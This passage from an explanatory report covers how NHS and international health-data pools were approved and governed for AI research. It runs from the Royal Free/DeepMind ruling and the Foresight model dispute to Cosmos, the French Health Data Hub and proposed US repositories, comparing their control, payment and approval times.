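The trust treated the transfer as part of patients' care, for which it could assume their consent. That argument works for a patient whose doctor receives an alert, but it is much weaker for over a million people whose records were used only to test the app, most of whom had nothing wrong with their kidneys. Caldicott advised that the trust had used an inappropriate legal basis.

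In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. It found that patients would not have expected this use of their records and that the trust had not shown it needed so many of them. The ICO required the trust to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effect on privacy and commission an audit, but did not fine it. The ruling was against the trust, as data controller, not DeepMind. A claim for damages on behalf of all 1.6 million patients failed in the Court of Appeal in December 2024.

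No evidence emerged that DeepMind had misused the records. The dispute was about permission, and it shows that a hospital cannot justify everything it does to develop a tool for care as "direct care".

### The 2021 plan for GP data

In May 2021 the NHS announced a new collection, General Practice Data for Planning and Research. It would copy coded GP records every day, including those on mental and sexual health, and replace direct identifiers with a code before the data left the practice. Collection was due to start on 1 July, which gave patients about six weeks to hear about it and object.

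Many patients opted out, and the share with a national opt-out nearly doubled in June. Ministers first moved the project's start to September and then dropped the date. They promised not to begin until patients who opted out late could have their data deleted, researchers could use the data only in a secure environment, and the government had run a proper information campaign.

The collection never started, so it could not have harmed anyone's privacy, but the extra opt-outs did harm research. At the national rate, they would have removed about 18 of the 800 patients with the invented disease at the forty hospitals, and researchers got no GP records in return.

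The NHS already had a similar dataset of coded GP histories, which it had begun collecting in 2020 for work on Covid-19. GP leaders had accepted the collection on the understanding that nobody would use the data for anything else.

### How researchers built Foresight

Foresight works much like Comet, predicting the next coded event in a patient's history. An earlier version, trained on the records of about 1.5 million London patients, was tested at two NHS trusts, according to King's College London. Researchers at King's and University College London (UCL) used the NHS England Secure Data Environment for the national version. ZME Science reports that they started from Meta's open model LLaMA 2 and used eight national datasets.

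NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes training data from 57 million people, covering more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, such as admissions, diagnoses and medications, from November 2018 to December 2023. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. Even 51 million patients would include about 1,000 people with the invented disease, more than the forty hospitals have.

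The researchers had access through a project on heart disease and Covid-19 that the NHS approved in 2020. The British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), ran the project for a group of universities. The centre's own board approved individual studies under that one permission, including Foresight, which began in 2023.

The public heard about it in May 2025, when the universities and HDR UK announced a model that could predict hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses.

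### The objections and the pause

The BMA and the RCGP said they had not known that anyone was training an AI model on GP data collected for Covid research. Through their joint IT committee, they asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the ICO. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported in June 2025 that NHS England had agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

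Neither organisation alleged a leak. The RCGP (2025) stressed that GPs are data controllers and said it wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". The college argued that if patients stop trusting GPs with their information, AI that could help those patients will suffer too.

The complaint was more pointed because, only a month earlier, NHS England had written to practices about extending OpenSAFELY, another platform for analysing GP records, from Covid to other research. GPs heard about that new use before it began.

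In July the campaign group medConfidential sent the ICO a detailed complaint, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). It mainly argued that Foresight had bypassed the normal checks. Under NHS England's published procedure, an independent Advisory Group for Data would review projects, and a second group, with members from the BMA and the RCGP, would review any that used GP data. medConfidential searched both groups' minutes and found no discussion of Foresight. When the parent project came up in February 2024, the minutes referred back to the GP group's discussions in June 2020 and July 2021, before Foresight existed.

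NHS England's actions support much of this. According to the minutes that medConfidential cites, by 5 June 2025 NHS England had suspended Foresight and ended the arrangement that let the centre's board approve studies. It then sent the board's pending projects to the Advisory Group for Data, which did not support most of them, though some of these probably needed only a better application. When the group later considered eight revised projects, it asked for assurance that any published results would come from Covid work and that applications would state any plan to build models.

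### Was Foresight Covid research?

The researchers argue that the project was COVID-19 research. NHS England describes its aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic". The pandemic delayed operations and diagnoses, and infection can lead to later heart disease. To measure such indirect effects, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the pandemic, and a model of the whole population's medical histories could help.

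This argument has no obvious limit. Covid affected nearly everyone, so almost any study of health in England since 2020 would qualify. The team's stated plans were also much wider than Covid. Its poster lists forecasting demand for services, predicting individual risk and simulating clinical trials. NHS England's case study includes extending the uses beyond Covid research as a next step, which implies that the team knew the existing permission did not cover other uses.

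The researchers have a stronger argument about benefit, because data on the whole population include minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom smaller datasets often miss. But the data also had gaps that matter for those patients. The team called the dataset "broad but shallow" because it had no doctors' notes, scans or blood tests, and a vocabulary of about 40,000 codes may leave out many rare diseases. Foresight would have tested what national data can do for rare conditions, but the team has published no results for them.

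### Could Foresight reveal anything about patients?

The researchers had good safeguards. Only approved researchers could see the records, and the data and the model stayed in the secure environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the records, the model or its results. Members of the public also helped approve the project.

The claim that the data were anonymous is much weaker, because the records were pseudonymised, with all of a person's events linked under one code. NIHR UCLH BRC's announcement, *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, referred to data from which personal information had been "stripped away", and the technology secretary called the data anonymised.

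medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. Her name and the children's dates of birth are gone, but the dates of her maternity care remain. Suppose all three births fell within the five years of data. Even with at least ten months between births, there are more than 300 million possible combinations of three dates. England has about 600,000 births a year, so at most a million women could have had three births in that time, and probably far fewer did. Nearly every one of them would have a unique set of dates. A researcher who knew the dates could find her record and, with it, every other diagnosis she has had.

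That researcher would have to be an approved user willing to break the rules, so the practical risk was low while everything stayed in the environment. In its complaint, medConfidential objected that the team had not assessed whether the model itself contained personal data. Audits of two hospital models found little memorisation on average, but nobody has published such an audit of Foresight. Without one, NHS England could not safely have let the model leave the environment.

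Patients also had little control over whether their data was used. The national opt-out did not apply, because the NHS had collected the GP data under an exception for the pandemic. The dataset left out only people who had separately opted out at their GP practice.

### The August 2026 paper

More than a year after the pause, the researchers and several current and former HDR UK staff published a paper on the model, which they now call Foresight-E. It reports that they had trained several versions, including one on the full training dataset, used the model to predict direct and indirect Covid outcomes for patients kept out of training, and begun to score those predictions. They had not asked NHS England to check the combined results for release, so the paper contains no figures for the model's accuracy. They conclude that such models will need transparent governance, public involvement and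 rigorous testing in real clinics.

medConfidential attacked the paper in a 2026 post, medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which is mainly about another project with some of the same leaders. Its best point concerns the original announcement. NHS England's case study states that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" for healthcare. If no result had left the environment, neither NHS England's press office nor the two ministers who praised the project can have seen evidence of how well it worked. medConfidential wants the team to produce checked results or admit that the announcement had no evidence behind it.

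Other parts of the criticism are less convincing. medConfidential treats the paper as an admission that the team broke the rules, but the passages it quotes only describe what the researchers did. It also argues that HDR UK must have controlled the data, because the paper lists the charity's data centre as the first contact for people who want access. That is weak evidence of control, since the centre could have been passing applications on. The centre's board also approved studies, which is much better evidence.

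The group also suggests that researchers could build and test such models inside the secure environment and release only their findings, for example that a drug works better for a certain kind of patient. Keeping the model inside would avoid most of the memorisation problem, but it would not give doctors a diagnostic tool for future patients.

### What NHS England and the regulator have decided

NHS England has kept Foresight paused and has not published its data protection officer's conclusions. The ICO has not published a decision either. In September 2025, the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, according to its information request log (*IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

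The only detailed account of the ICO's findings comes from medConfidential, one of the complainants. By that account, the ICO found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, which removed the basis of the complaint against HDR UK. The ICO accepted Foresight as a Covid project because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurances that it was one, but also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules.

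If that account is right, the outcome resembles the Royal Free case, in that the public body that held the data was responsible for how others used them and the fault lay in the approval. medConfidential itself wrote in 2025 that researchers could have done the project safely through the agreed process. It points out that HDR UK has never sent Foresight to the Advisory Group for Data, even though the other projects went there after the pause.

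medConfidential reports that a new government direction in 2026 authorised reuse of the Covid GP data, after years of lobbying by researchers. A project like Foresight might now get permission more easily. However, the direction does not show that the 2020 permission covered an AI model in 2023, and it changed the terms after GPs had already supplied the data.

### The Federated Data Platform

The NHS Federated Data Platform has caused a larger public argument, though it is meant for running hospitals, not training AI. It is also unrelated to federated learning. The software sits on top of a hospital's existing systems and shows their data together, so that staff can, for instance, match patients on a waiting list with free operating theatres. According to *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), each hospital trust has its own version and is the data controller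 for it. NHS England runs a national version, and local bodies remove names and NHS numbers before sending data to it.

A group of companies led by Palantir, an American firm known for its work with defence and intelligence agencies, won the contract in November 2023. It is worth about $440 million, according to Digital Journal's *UK fears grow over AI giant Palantir's health service deal* (2026). Critics question whether the competition was fair, whether Palantir's values fit the NHS, whether the evidence of benefits is good enough, and how easily the NHS could change supplier. NHS England and Palantir reply that the competition was open, that the contract protects the NHS against dependence on one supplier, and that the platform is improving services.

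Privacy is also a concern. Stan (2026), in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*, reported in July that NHS England's paperwork had failed to disclose that Palantir staff can see identifiable patient data. A supplier's engineers often need some access to the systems they maintain, and the law allows it if they act only on the NHS's instructions. But the failure to disclose it was serious, because patients and hospitals rely on those documents to judge the risk. medConfidential had already complained in 2025 that NHS England was not publishing the platform's privacy assessments as it had promised.

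The platform has also begun to take in GP records, and by September 2026 it was receiving data from five surgeries (Nicholson, 2026, *Palantir's NHS platform expands into GP patient data sharing*).

The first three years of the contract end in March 2027, and it can run for up to seven. Two parliamentary committees recommended that the government not extend it. NHS England had until December 2026 to tell the suppliers if it wanted to stop.

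This dispute could affect researchers even though their work does not depend on the platform. Powell lists public trust in how the NHS uses its data among the concerns about the platform, and patients who lose that trust may use the national opt-out. Their records would then be missing from many research datasets, but their hospitals could still use the platform for their care.

### The Single Patient Record

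The government's ten-year health plan of July 2025 promised a Single Patient Record, which would bring together what GPs, hospitals and other services hold about a person. Staff would use it for care, and patients would be able to see it in the NHS App from 2028.

Linking hospital records could help people with rare diseases more than most. A patient who attends both a local hospital and a distant specialist centre would have one record, linked by NHS number, instead of two partial ones.

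The main objection is that a national record would weaken GPs' control, as data controllers, over who may use their patients' records. medConfidential said in its 2025 complaint that the health secretary wanted to move decisions about access to GP data from the profession to government. It argues that the NHS App should show patients every project that uses their data. That would be a useful safeguard, since most people learned of Foresight from the press.

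The national opt-out would not keep anyone out of a record used for care. The important question for AI is whether the government will allow secondary uses of the Single Patient Record, and which opt-out would apply. If the government adds research later, as it did with the Covid data, it will repeat the dispute over Foresight with much fuller records.

### The Health Data Research Service

In April 2025 the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, announced a Health Data Research Service with funding of up to £600 million. Researchers would apply in one place for access to national health data instead of negotiating with each body that holds some. According to Pulse, a major review for the government in 2024 called a central system for access to GP data England's "highest data priority".

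For the invented disease, one application could replace forty, similar to how the European Health Data Space is meant to work. The service could also prevent a repeat of Foresight's approval problem if one independent group reviewed every project and published its decisions.

Critics are more worried about whose records the new service will cover. In 2025 the government promised to share, for research, the GP data of people who had joined studies such as UK Biobank and given consent. medConfidential says that HDR UK wants to extend this to people who never agreed, and gives the Covid GP dataset as the main example. HDR UK is separate from the new service, despite the similar name.

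The group also objects that the service is funded for only five years. Patients' records would remain useful to researchers for much longer, so a later government would have to decide who looks after the access rules when the funding ends.

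## Who controls a shared pool, and who benefits from it?

The organisation that runs a pool usually has more control over it than the hospitals that supply the records, and patients seldom have a formal say. In return, hospitals may get access to the whole pool, useful software or money. Patients benefit only if the research eventually improves care. There is little evidence about which arrangement works best, partly because pools publish different figures.

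### Four working pools

Cosmos, the largest of the pools, supplied the records used to train Epic's Comet models. Epic's *About Cosmos* lists 304 million patients and 2,070 hospitals, so the pool should include about 6,000 people with the invented disease. Only people affiliated with participating health systems, all of which use Epic's software, can access it directly.

Mayo Clinic Platform_Connect has eight member organisations in seven countries, including hospitals in Canada, Israel, Kenya and South Korea. According to ICT&health's *Mayo Clinic and Einstein Hospital Israelita expand data collaboration* (2026), each member keeps control of its own de-identified data. Researchers and technology companies use the data in a secure environment to develop and test AI tools.

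American health systems founded the company Truveta to sell access to their combined records. Truveta's *How AI and real-world data are rewriting the rare disease playbook* (2025) reports that the pool covers more than 120 million patients from 900 hospitals. The drug company Regeneron and the gene-sequencing company Illumina invested in Truveta in 2025.

A 2019 law created France's public Plateforme des données de santé, also known as the Health Data Hub, to give researchers access to health data that doesn't include names. Its main source is the national health insurance claims database, which it can link to registries and hospital databases. The platform's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) gives its 2025 budget as €20.6 million, which came from public health insurance spending.

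| Question | Cosmos | Mayo Clinic Platform_Connect | Truveta | French platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the data? | Epic, with an elected council | Each member controls its own | Truveta | A public body with 56 members |
| Who admits users? | Each health system for its own staff, and Epic for most research with outside funding | Members keep control of their data | Truveta | The data protection authority, after a committee's advice, for projects outside the simplified procedures |
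| What do contributors get? | Free use of the whole pool and a share of some payments | Joint studies and help with testing AI | A stake in the company, for the health systems that own it | Payment when companies use some databases |
| May companies use the data? | They can fund approved studies, and Epic can improve its own software | Yes, in the secure environment | Yes, as customers | Yes, for projects in the public interest |
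| Must patients be told? | The contract does not require it | It depends on each member's country | Federal law does not require it for de-identified data | Usually, with exceptions |

### Who can stop a use of the records?

Hospitals that contribute to Cosmos can't take their records back. Epic's *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025) gives Epic and the other users a "perpetual and irrevocable license" to each hospital's data. A hospital can leave at any time, but the records it has already sent stay in the pool so that researchers can continue and recheck their work. That is reasonable, since nobody can repeat a study if a tenth of its patients' records are gone. But a hospital that objects to a later use can only stop sending new records. Epic has to return or destroy the data only if it closes Cosmos.

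According to Epic's *Cosmos Governance*, the participating organisations elect a 15-member council to oversee the rules. Changes to the rules need a majority of the council and Epic's consent. Epic still has more power than the council because it can revise the council's operating procedures by itself. The agreement does not reserve a seat for patients. It also requires hospitals, as far as the law allows, to protect Epic and the council against claims from the hospitals' own patients about how the pool is overseen.

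Mayo's arrangement gives each member much more control, but a project may be less stable if a member can withdraw its data. Losing one of eight members could remove a large share of the patients with a rare disease.

The French system spreads control more widely. Its 56 members fall into nine groups, including the state, insurers, hospitals, patients and industry. Each group has one seat on the board, except the state, which has two. The chair, Gérard Raymond, is also president of France Assos Santé, the federation of patients' associations. A committee, rather than the board, judges each project's purpose and scientific quality. The data protection authority, CNIL, then decides whether to authorise the project, though most projects do not need its individual review because they follow one of its standard procedures.

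### What companies can do, and what they pay

Epic says that nobody can sell Cosmos data or buy access to them, but a company that funds a study using the data may have to pay Epic. Epic passes a portion of this money to "some or all" of the contributing organisations, though the agreement gives no formula for dividing it. A hospital can use the pool freely for research that it funds itself. Epic has to approve studies funded by anyone else, with a faster procedure for government and charity funding. A company can fund a study that aims to improve care, but not one carried out mainly for commercial gain.

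Epic can also use the records to improve its own software, and the agreement gives hospitals no share of the money this earns. This permission could be worth far more than the research payments, since Epic has used the pool to train its Curiosity models. Hospitals may still consider the exchange fair because they pay no fee for Cosmos and could never assemble such a pool themselves.

Truveta's customers include drug companies. One team used its data to study Pompe disease, a rare inherited condition that weakens the muscles. The records can show the time from first symptoms to diagnosis, lung function, and when patients began to need a wheelchair. Some of these facts appear only in doctors' notes, so a pool of diagnosis codes would miss them. Truveta's account is marketing, and it describes what companies can measure without reporting what this team found. But the example shows why companies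 would pay for such data, which could help them plan a gene therapy trial.

In France, 59 of the 233 projects that the platform supported in 2025 involved companies, 34 of them start-ups. The platform has worked out standard prices for companies' access, so that some of the money goes to the teams that built the databases. It has also drawn up principles to protect those teams' own research plans. Specialists who run a rare-disease registry may have spent years collecting a few hundred cases and would not want a better-funded group to publish first.

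### Who does the work and who gains?

Each hospital bears the cost of preparing its own records. Cosmos participants must match their local codes to standard ones and update the matches whenever the codes change. Much of this work costs about the same for a small hospital as for a large one, so the cost per patient is higher at the small hospital. Public money can help. French authorities have spent €75 million on hospital data warehouses, according to *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (Boero, 2026).

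If a pool earns money, the rule for dividing it can determine which hospital benefits most. Suppose a company pays €100,000 for access to the records of the specialist centre and the large hospital in the earlier example. The centre has 100 patients, 45 with the rare disease, and the hospital has 900, 5 with the disease. If the pool pays by the number of records, the centre gets €10,000 and the hospital €90,000. If it pays by the number of rare cases, the amounts are reversed.

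Paying hospitals per case seems fairer, because those are the records the company wants. But it would encourage hospitals to record the diagnosis too often, as Zoch and colleagues feared when Germany linked rare-disease codes to billing. It would be safer to pay each hospital's actual costs first and share only what is left in proportion to confirmed cases.

Small hospitals have the most to gain from a shared model. In the collagen VI study, for example, UCL gained far more than the much larger NIH centre. A large centre might therefore ask why it should do most of the work. It also benefits, because it needs other hospitals' patients to find out whether its model works elsewhere, and its own records of patients who also attend other hospitals are incomplete.

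The small hospitals that would gain most may be the least able to join. They have fewer staff to prepare data, and those that do not use Epic's software cannot join Cosmos at all. Mayo offers a partial solution, Platform_Insights, which gives other health organisations AI tools and advice based on the work of its network, so they do not have to build the infrastructure. But a hospital that only receives a finished model adds none of its patients' data to the training set, so the model may work poorly for those patients.

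### What patients with rare diseases get back

Patients with rare diseases have data that companies can't easily replace. A company that can't use one asthma patient's records has millions of others, but if it loses 100 of the 800 patients with the invented disease, it loses an eighth of the evidence. Yet each patient alone has almost no bargaining power, and under the American systems may never learn that a company used their record.

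Commercial interest can also lead to treatments that patients struggle to afford. Truveta reports that drug makers are returning to rare diseases partly because a change in federal policy exempts more of their drugs from price negotiations with Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Without that incentive, some of these drugs might never be developed. Still, patients whose records helped develop a drug could reasonably ask for something in return, such as published results, early access to trials or a limit on the price. The Cosmos rules include none of these conditions.

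Some benefits are more direct. Cosmos's Look-Alikes tool puts doctors in touch with others who treat patients with similar rare characteristics, which could help a patient straight away, without any new model. In France, patients' associations can ask the platform for simple counts from the claims data. In 2025 it gave one association an updated count of people with vasculitis, a group of mostly rare diseases that inflame the blood vessels. Associations can use such figures to argue for a specialist clinic or to persuade a company that a trial is feasible.

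France also tells patients more. Its public register listed more than 13,000 projects at the end of 2025, with the expected benefit, the data used and a contact for each. A woman with a rare disease could use it to find out who was studying the disease, but not whether her own record was in a project. The data protection authority has been working on clearer criteria for exempting researchers from the usual duty to inform each person.

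Cosmos relies more on data safeguards than on informing patients. Hospitals send a limited data set, but Epic says users see only fully de-identified data and can't take individual records out. Users must state their purpose and disclose who is funding them.

### Depending on one supplier

A hospital that stops maintaining Epic's main record software loses its right to use Cosmos, but the records it contributed stay there. This makes it harder to switch suppliers, and increasingly so as Cosmos becomes more useful. But a shared supplier also makes the records much easier to combine. The German university hospitals, which each ran their own systems, needed many rounds of corrections even to produce counts.

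In France, the dispute was about the company that stored the data. The platform chose Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2019 without a competitive tender, PYMNTS reports. Critics objected that American law can require American companies to hand over even data they store abroad. The French data protection authority declined to approve a permanent transfer of the full claims database to the platform. In 2020 the health minister promised a new host within 18 months, but according to a later question in the Assemblée nationale, the promise had not been kept.

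The dispute also slowed research. Because the platform had no full copy of the claims, its staff had to send programs to the national health insurer, which extracted the data for each project. Euronews (2026) reports that a 2024 law required sensitive data to be hosted with guarantees of protection from foreign control. In April 2026 the platform chose the French company Scaleway as its host. According to Plateforme des données de santé (2026), the platform should be able to manage its own copy of the main database between the end of 2026 and early 2027.

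Its director, Hela Ghariani, described the move under oath to a parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 33*, 2026). Eight companies made offers, but none met all of the 350-plus technical requirements. The platform will have to run both systems for 12 to 18 months because more than 250 projects are still on Azure. Ghariani expected little difference in long-term cost, and said the move would deliver data faster but would not change how projects are approved.

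Changing the host will not settle the issue across Europe, because the European Health Data Space does not require the French level of protection against foreign laws. Ghariani expects France to refuse to send data to countries with weaker rules and others to challenge those refusals in court. For a disease that affects 1 person in a million, such a refusal could remove about 70 French patients from a European project.

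Public hospitals in France have a similar problem. Boero reports that in November 2026 the state auditor, the Cour des comptes, recognised progress on the hospitals' data warehouses but regretted that the hosting was still not fully sovereign.

### A public repository for the United States

The United States has no public equivalent of the French platform for hospital records. In July 2026, staff at NORC, a research organisation, and the US health department proposed rules for a public repository of AI training data in *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues, 2026). The proposals are not official policy.

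The repository would hold de-identified and synthetic records in two tiers. Anyone could use the low-risk tier. The other tier would hold sensitive data, including data on rare diseases, and its users would have to sign an agreement covering their purpose, how long they could keep the data, and their duty to report privacy problems. A committee that included patients or data contributors, clinicians and AI researchers would oversee the rules.

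Contributing institutions would keep full ownership of their data, and their agreements would limit how long the repository could hold it. They would also have to explain how they obtained patients' consent and told patients that their records would train AI. This requirement is much stricter than current federal law, and many existing hospital datasets would probably fail it or have to rely on an exception.

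Ryan and colleagues also recommend a statistical assessment of how easily someone could identify patients, which would protect people with rare diseases better than safe harbor. But the proposals let the committee decide who may download data, and the UK Biobank case suggests that a time limit on a downloaded copy works only if the user deletes it. Keeping the rare-disease tier inside a secure data environment would be safer.

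The evidence behind the proposals is limited. NORC's *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026) reviews 34 sources and notes that best practices for such repositories are "underexplored". The team did not test the rules on a working repository.

### The ARPA-H imaging marketplace

Another American project would put more emphasis on what hospitals get in return. On 16 November 2026, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal funder of ambitious medical research, announced Harbor Health Cloud, a marketplace for medical images. *ARPA-H backs a national marketplace for hospital scans and pathology slides* (Deans, 2026) reports that the team leading it includes Boston Children's Hospital and the University of Utah. ARPA-H had earlier sought proposals for this kind of exchange through its INDEX programme.

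Hospitals already pay to store scans and slides. Under the plan, they could offer de-identified copies to developers and use the marketplace's tools to study their own collections. Rafid Fadul, ARPA-H's chief medical officer, gave the example of a rural hospital with useful images but no staff or software to analyse them. He also mentioned acoustic neuromas, uncommon tumours on the nerve between the ear and the brain. A doctor may see few of them, but scans from many hospitals could show which features predict how a tumour will develop.

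That would work only if the marketplace also recorded how each scan was taken and what happened to the patient. Without those details, a model could learn to recognise a hospital's scanner, as the pneumonia models did. Fadul mentioned possible financial gains for hospitals but did not specify the fees, the terms, or who could apply for access. Payment could attract the small hospitals that other pools miss, but it could also fill the marketplace with common scans that are cheap to supply.

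### Does any arrangement work better?

Approval times are the easiest figures to compare, though the systems measure different things. In Finland, a central authority called Findata grants permits to use health data from several sources. Quantify Research's *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025) reports that Findata made 340 decisions in 2024, in a median of 82 days. More than half were amendments to existing permits, which may be simpler, so new projects may have waited longer.

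France publishes legal limits instead of actual times. The platform has 7 days to check an application, the committee has one month and the data protection authority has two. The committee and the authority can extend their deadlines. The process should take a little over three months, or six if both extend once. If either body misses its deadline, the law treats its answer as favourable. These times exclude preparing the application and delivering the data.

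The best comparison comes from a European pilot that took the same kind of study through several systems. *The European Health Data Space in communicable diseases surveillance and monitoring* reports that approval and access took 1 to 12 months at the national centres and 1 to 4 months through DARWIN EU, the European Medicines Agency's standing network of databases. France was slow partly because two committees reviewed the application one after the other. Croatia, which used an existing template and a single board, approved the study in under six months. This suggests that standing agreements and fewer successive reviews save time, but the pilot covered too few databases to show how much.

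Centralising permits does not always simplify the process. *European health regulations reduce registry-based research* describes a 2021 survey of 430 Finnish doctors, in which 79 per cent found the permit process more complex than before and 55 per cent reported delays. Doctors who were annoyed with the new system were probably more likely to answer, and the law was only two years old. Still, Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use* attributes the later reform to criticism that the law was unclear and difficult to apply. Since 2026, clinical studies that use such data no longer need a permit under the act, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data*.

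Cosmos is probably the fastest to use, since approved users can query the data without making a separate request. This is partly because it skips the independent review that French projects outside the simplified procedures receive. The Foresight dispute in England began with a similar omission. Skipping a review can save weeks, but it can delay a pool by years if the public later objects.

The number of projects measures a system's activity but not its usefulness. Health Data Hub (2025) reports 158 projects on the French platform, and the total rose to 233 a year later. Only 27 of the 158 had produced interim or final results, though many had not had time to finish.

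There is even less evidence on audits and patient representation. Epic audits everything users do in Cosmos, which should deter misuse, but it does not report on its public pages how often it has found any. France's state auditor has publicly examined hospitals' data warehouses. France also gives patients the most formal power, but nobody has shown that this changes which projects go ahead, and the French platform had a long dispute over Microsoft even with a patients' leader as chair.

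For the invented disease, the most useful information would be how many of the 800 patients' records a project received, how long it took to get them, and whether any patient was diagnosed or treated differently as a result. The French and Finnish totals don't include any of this.
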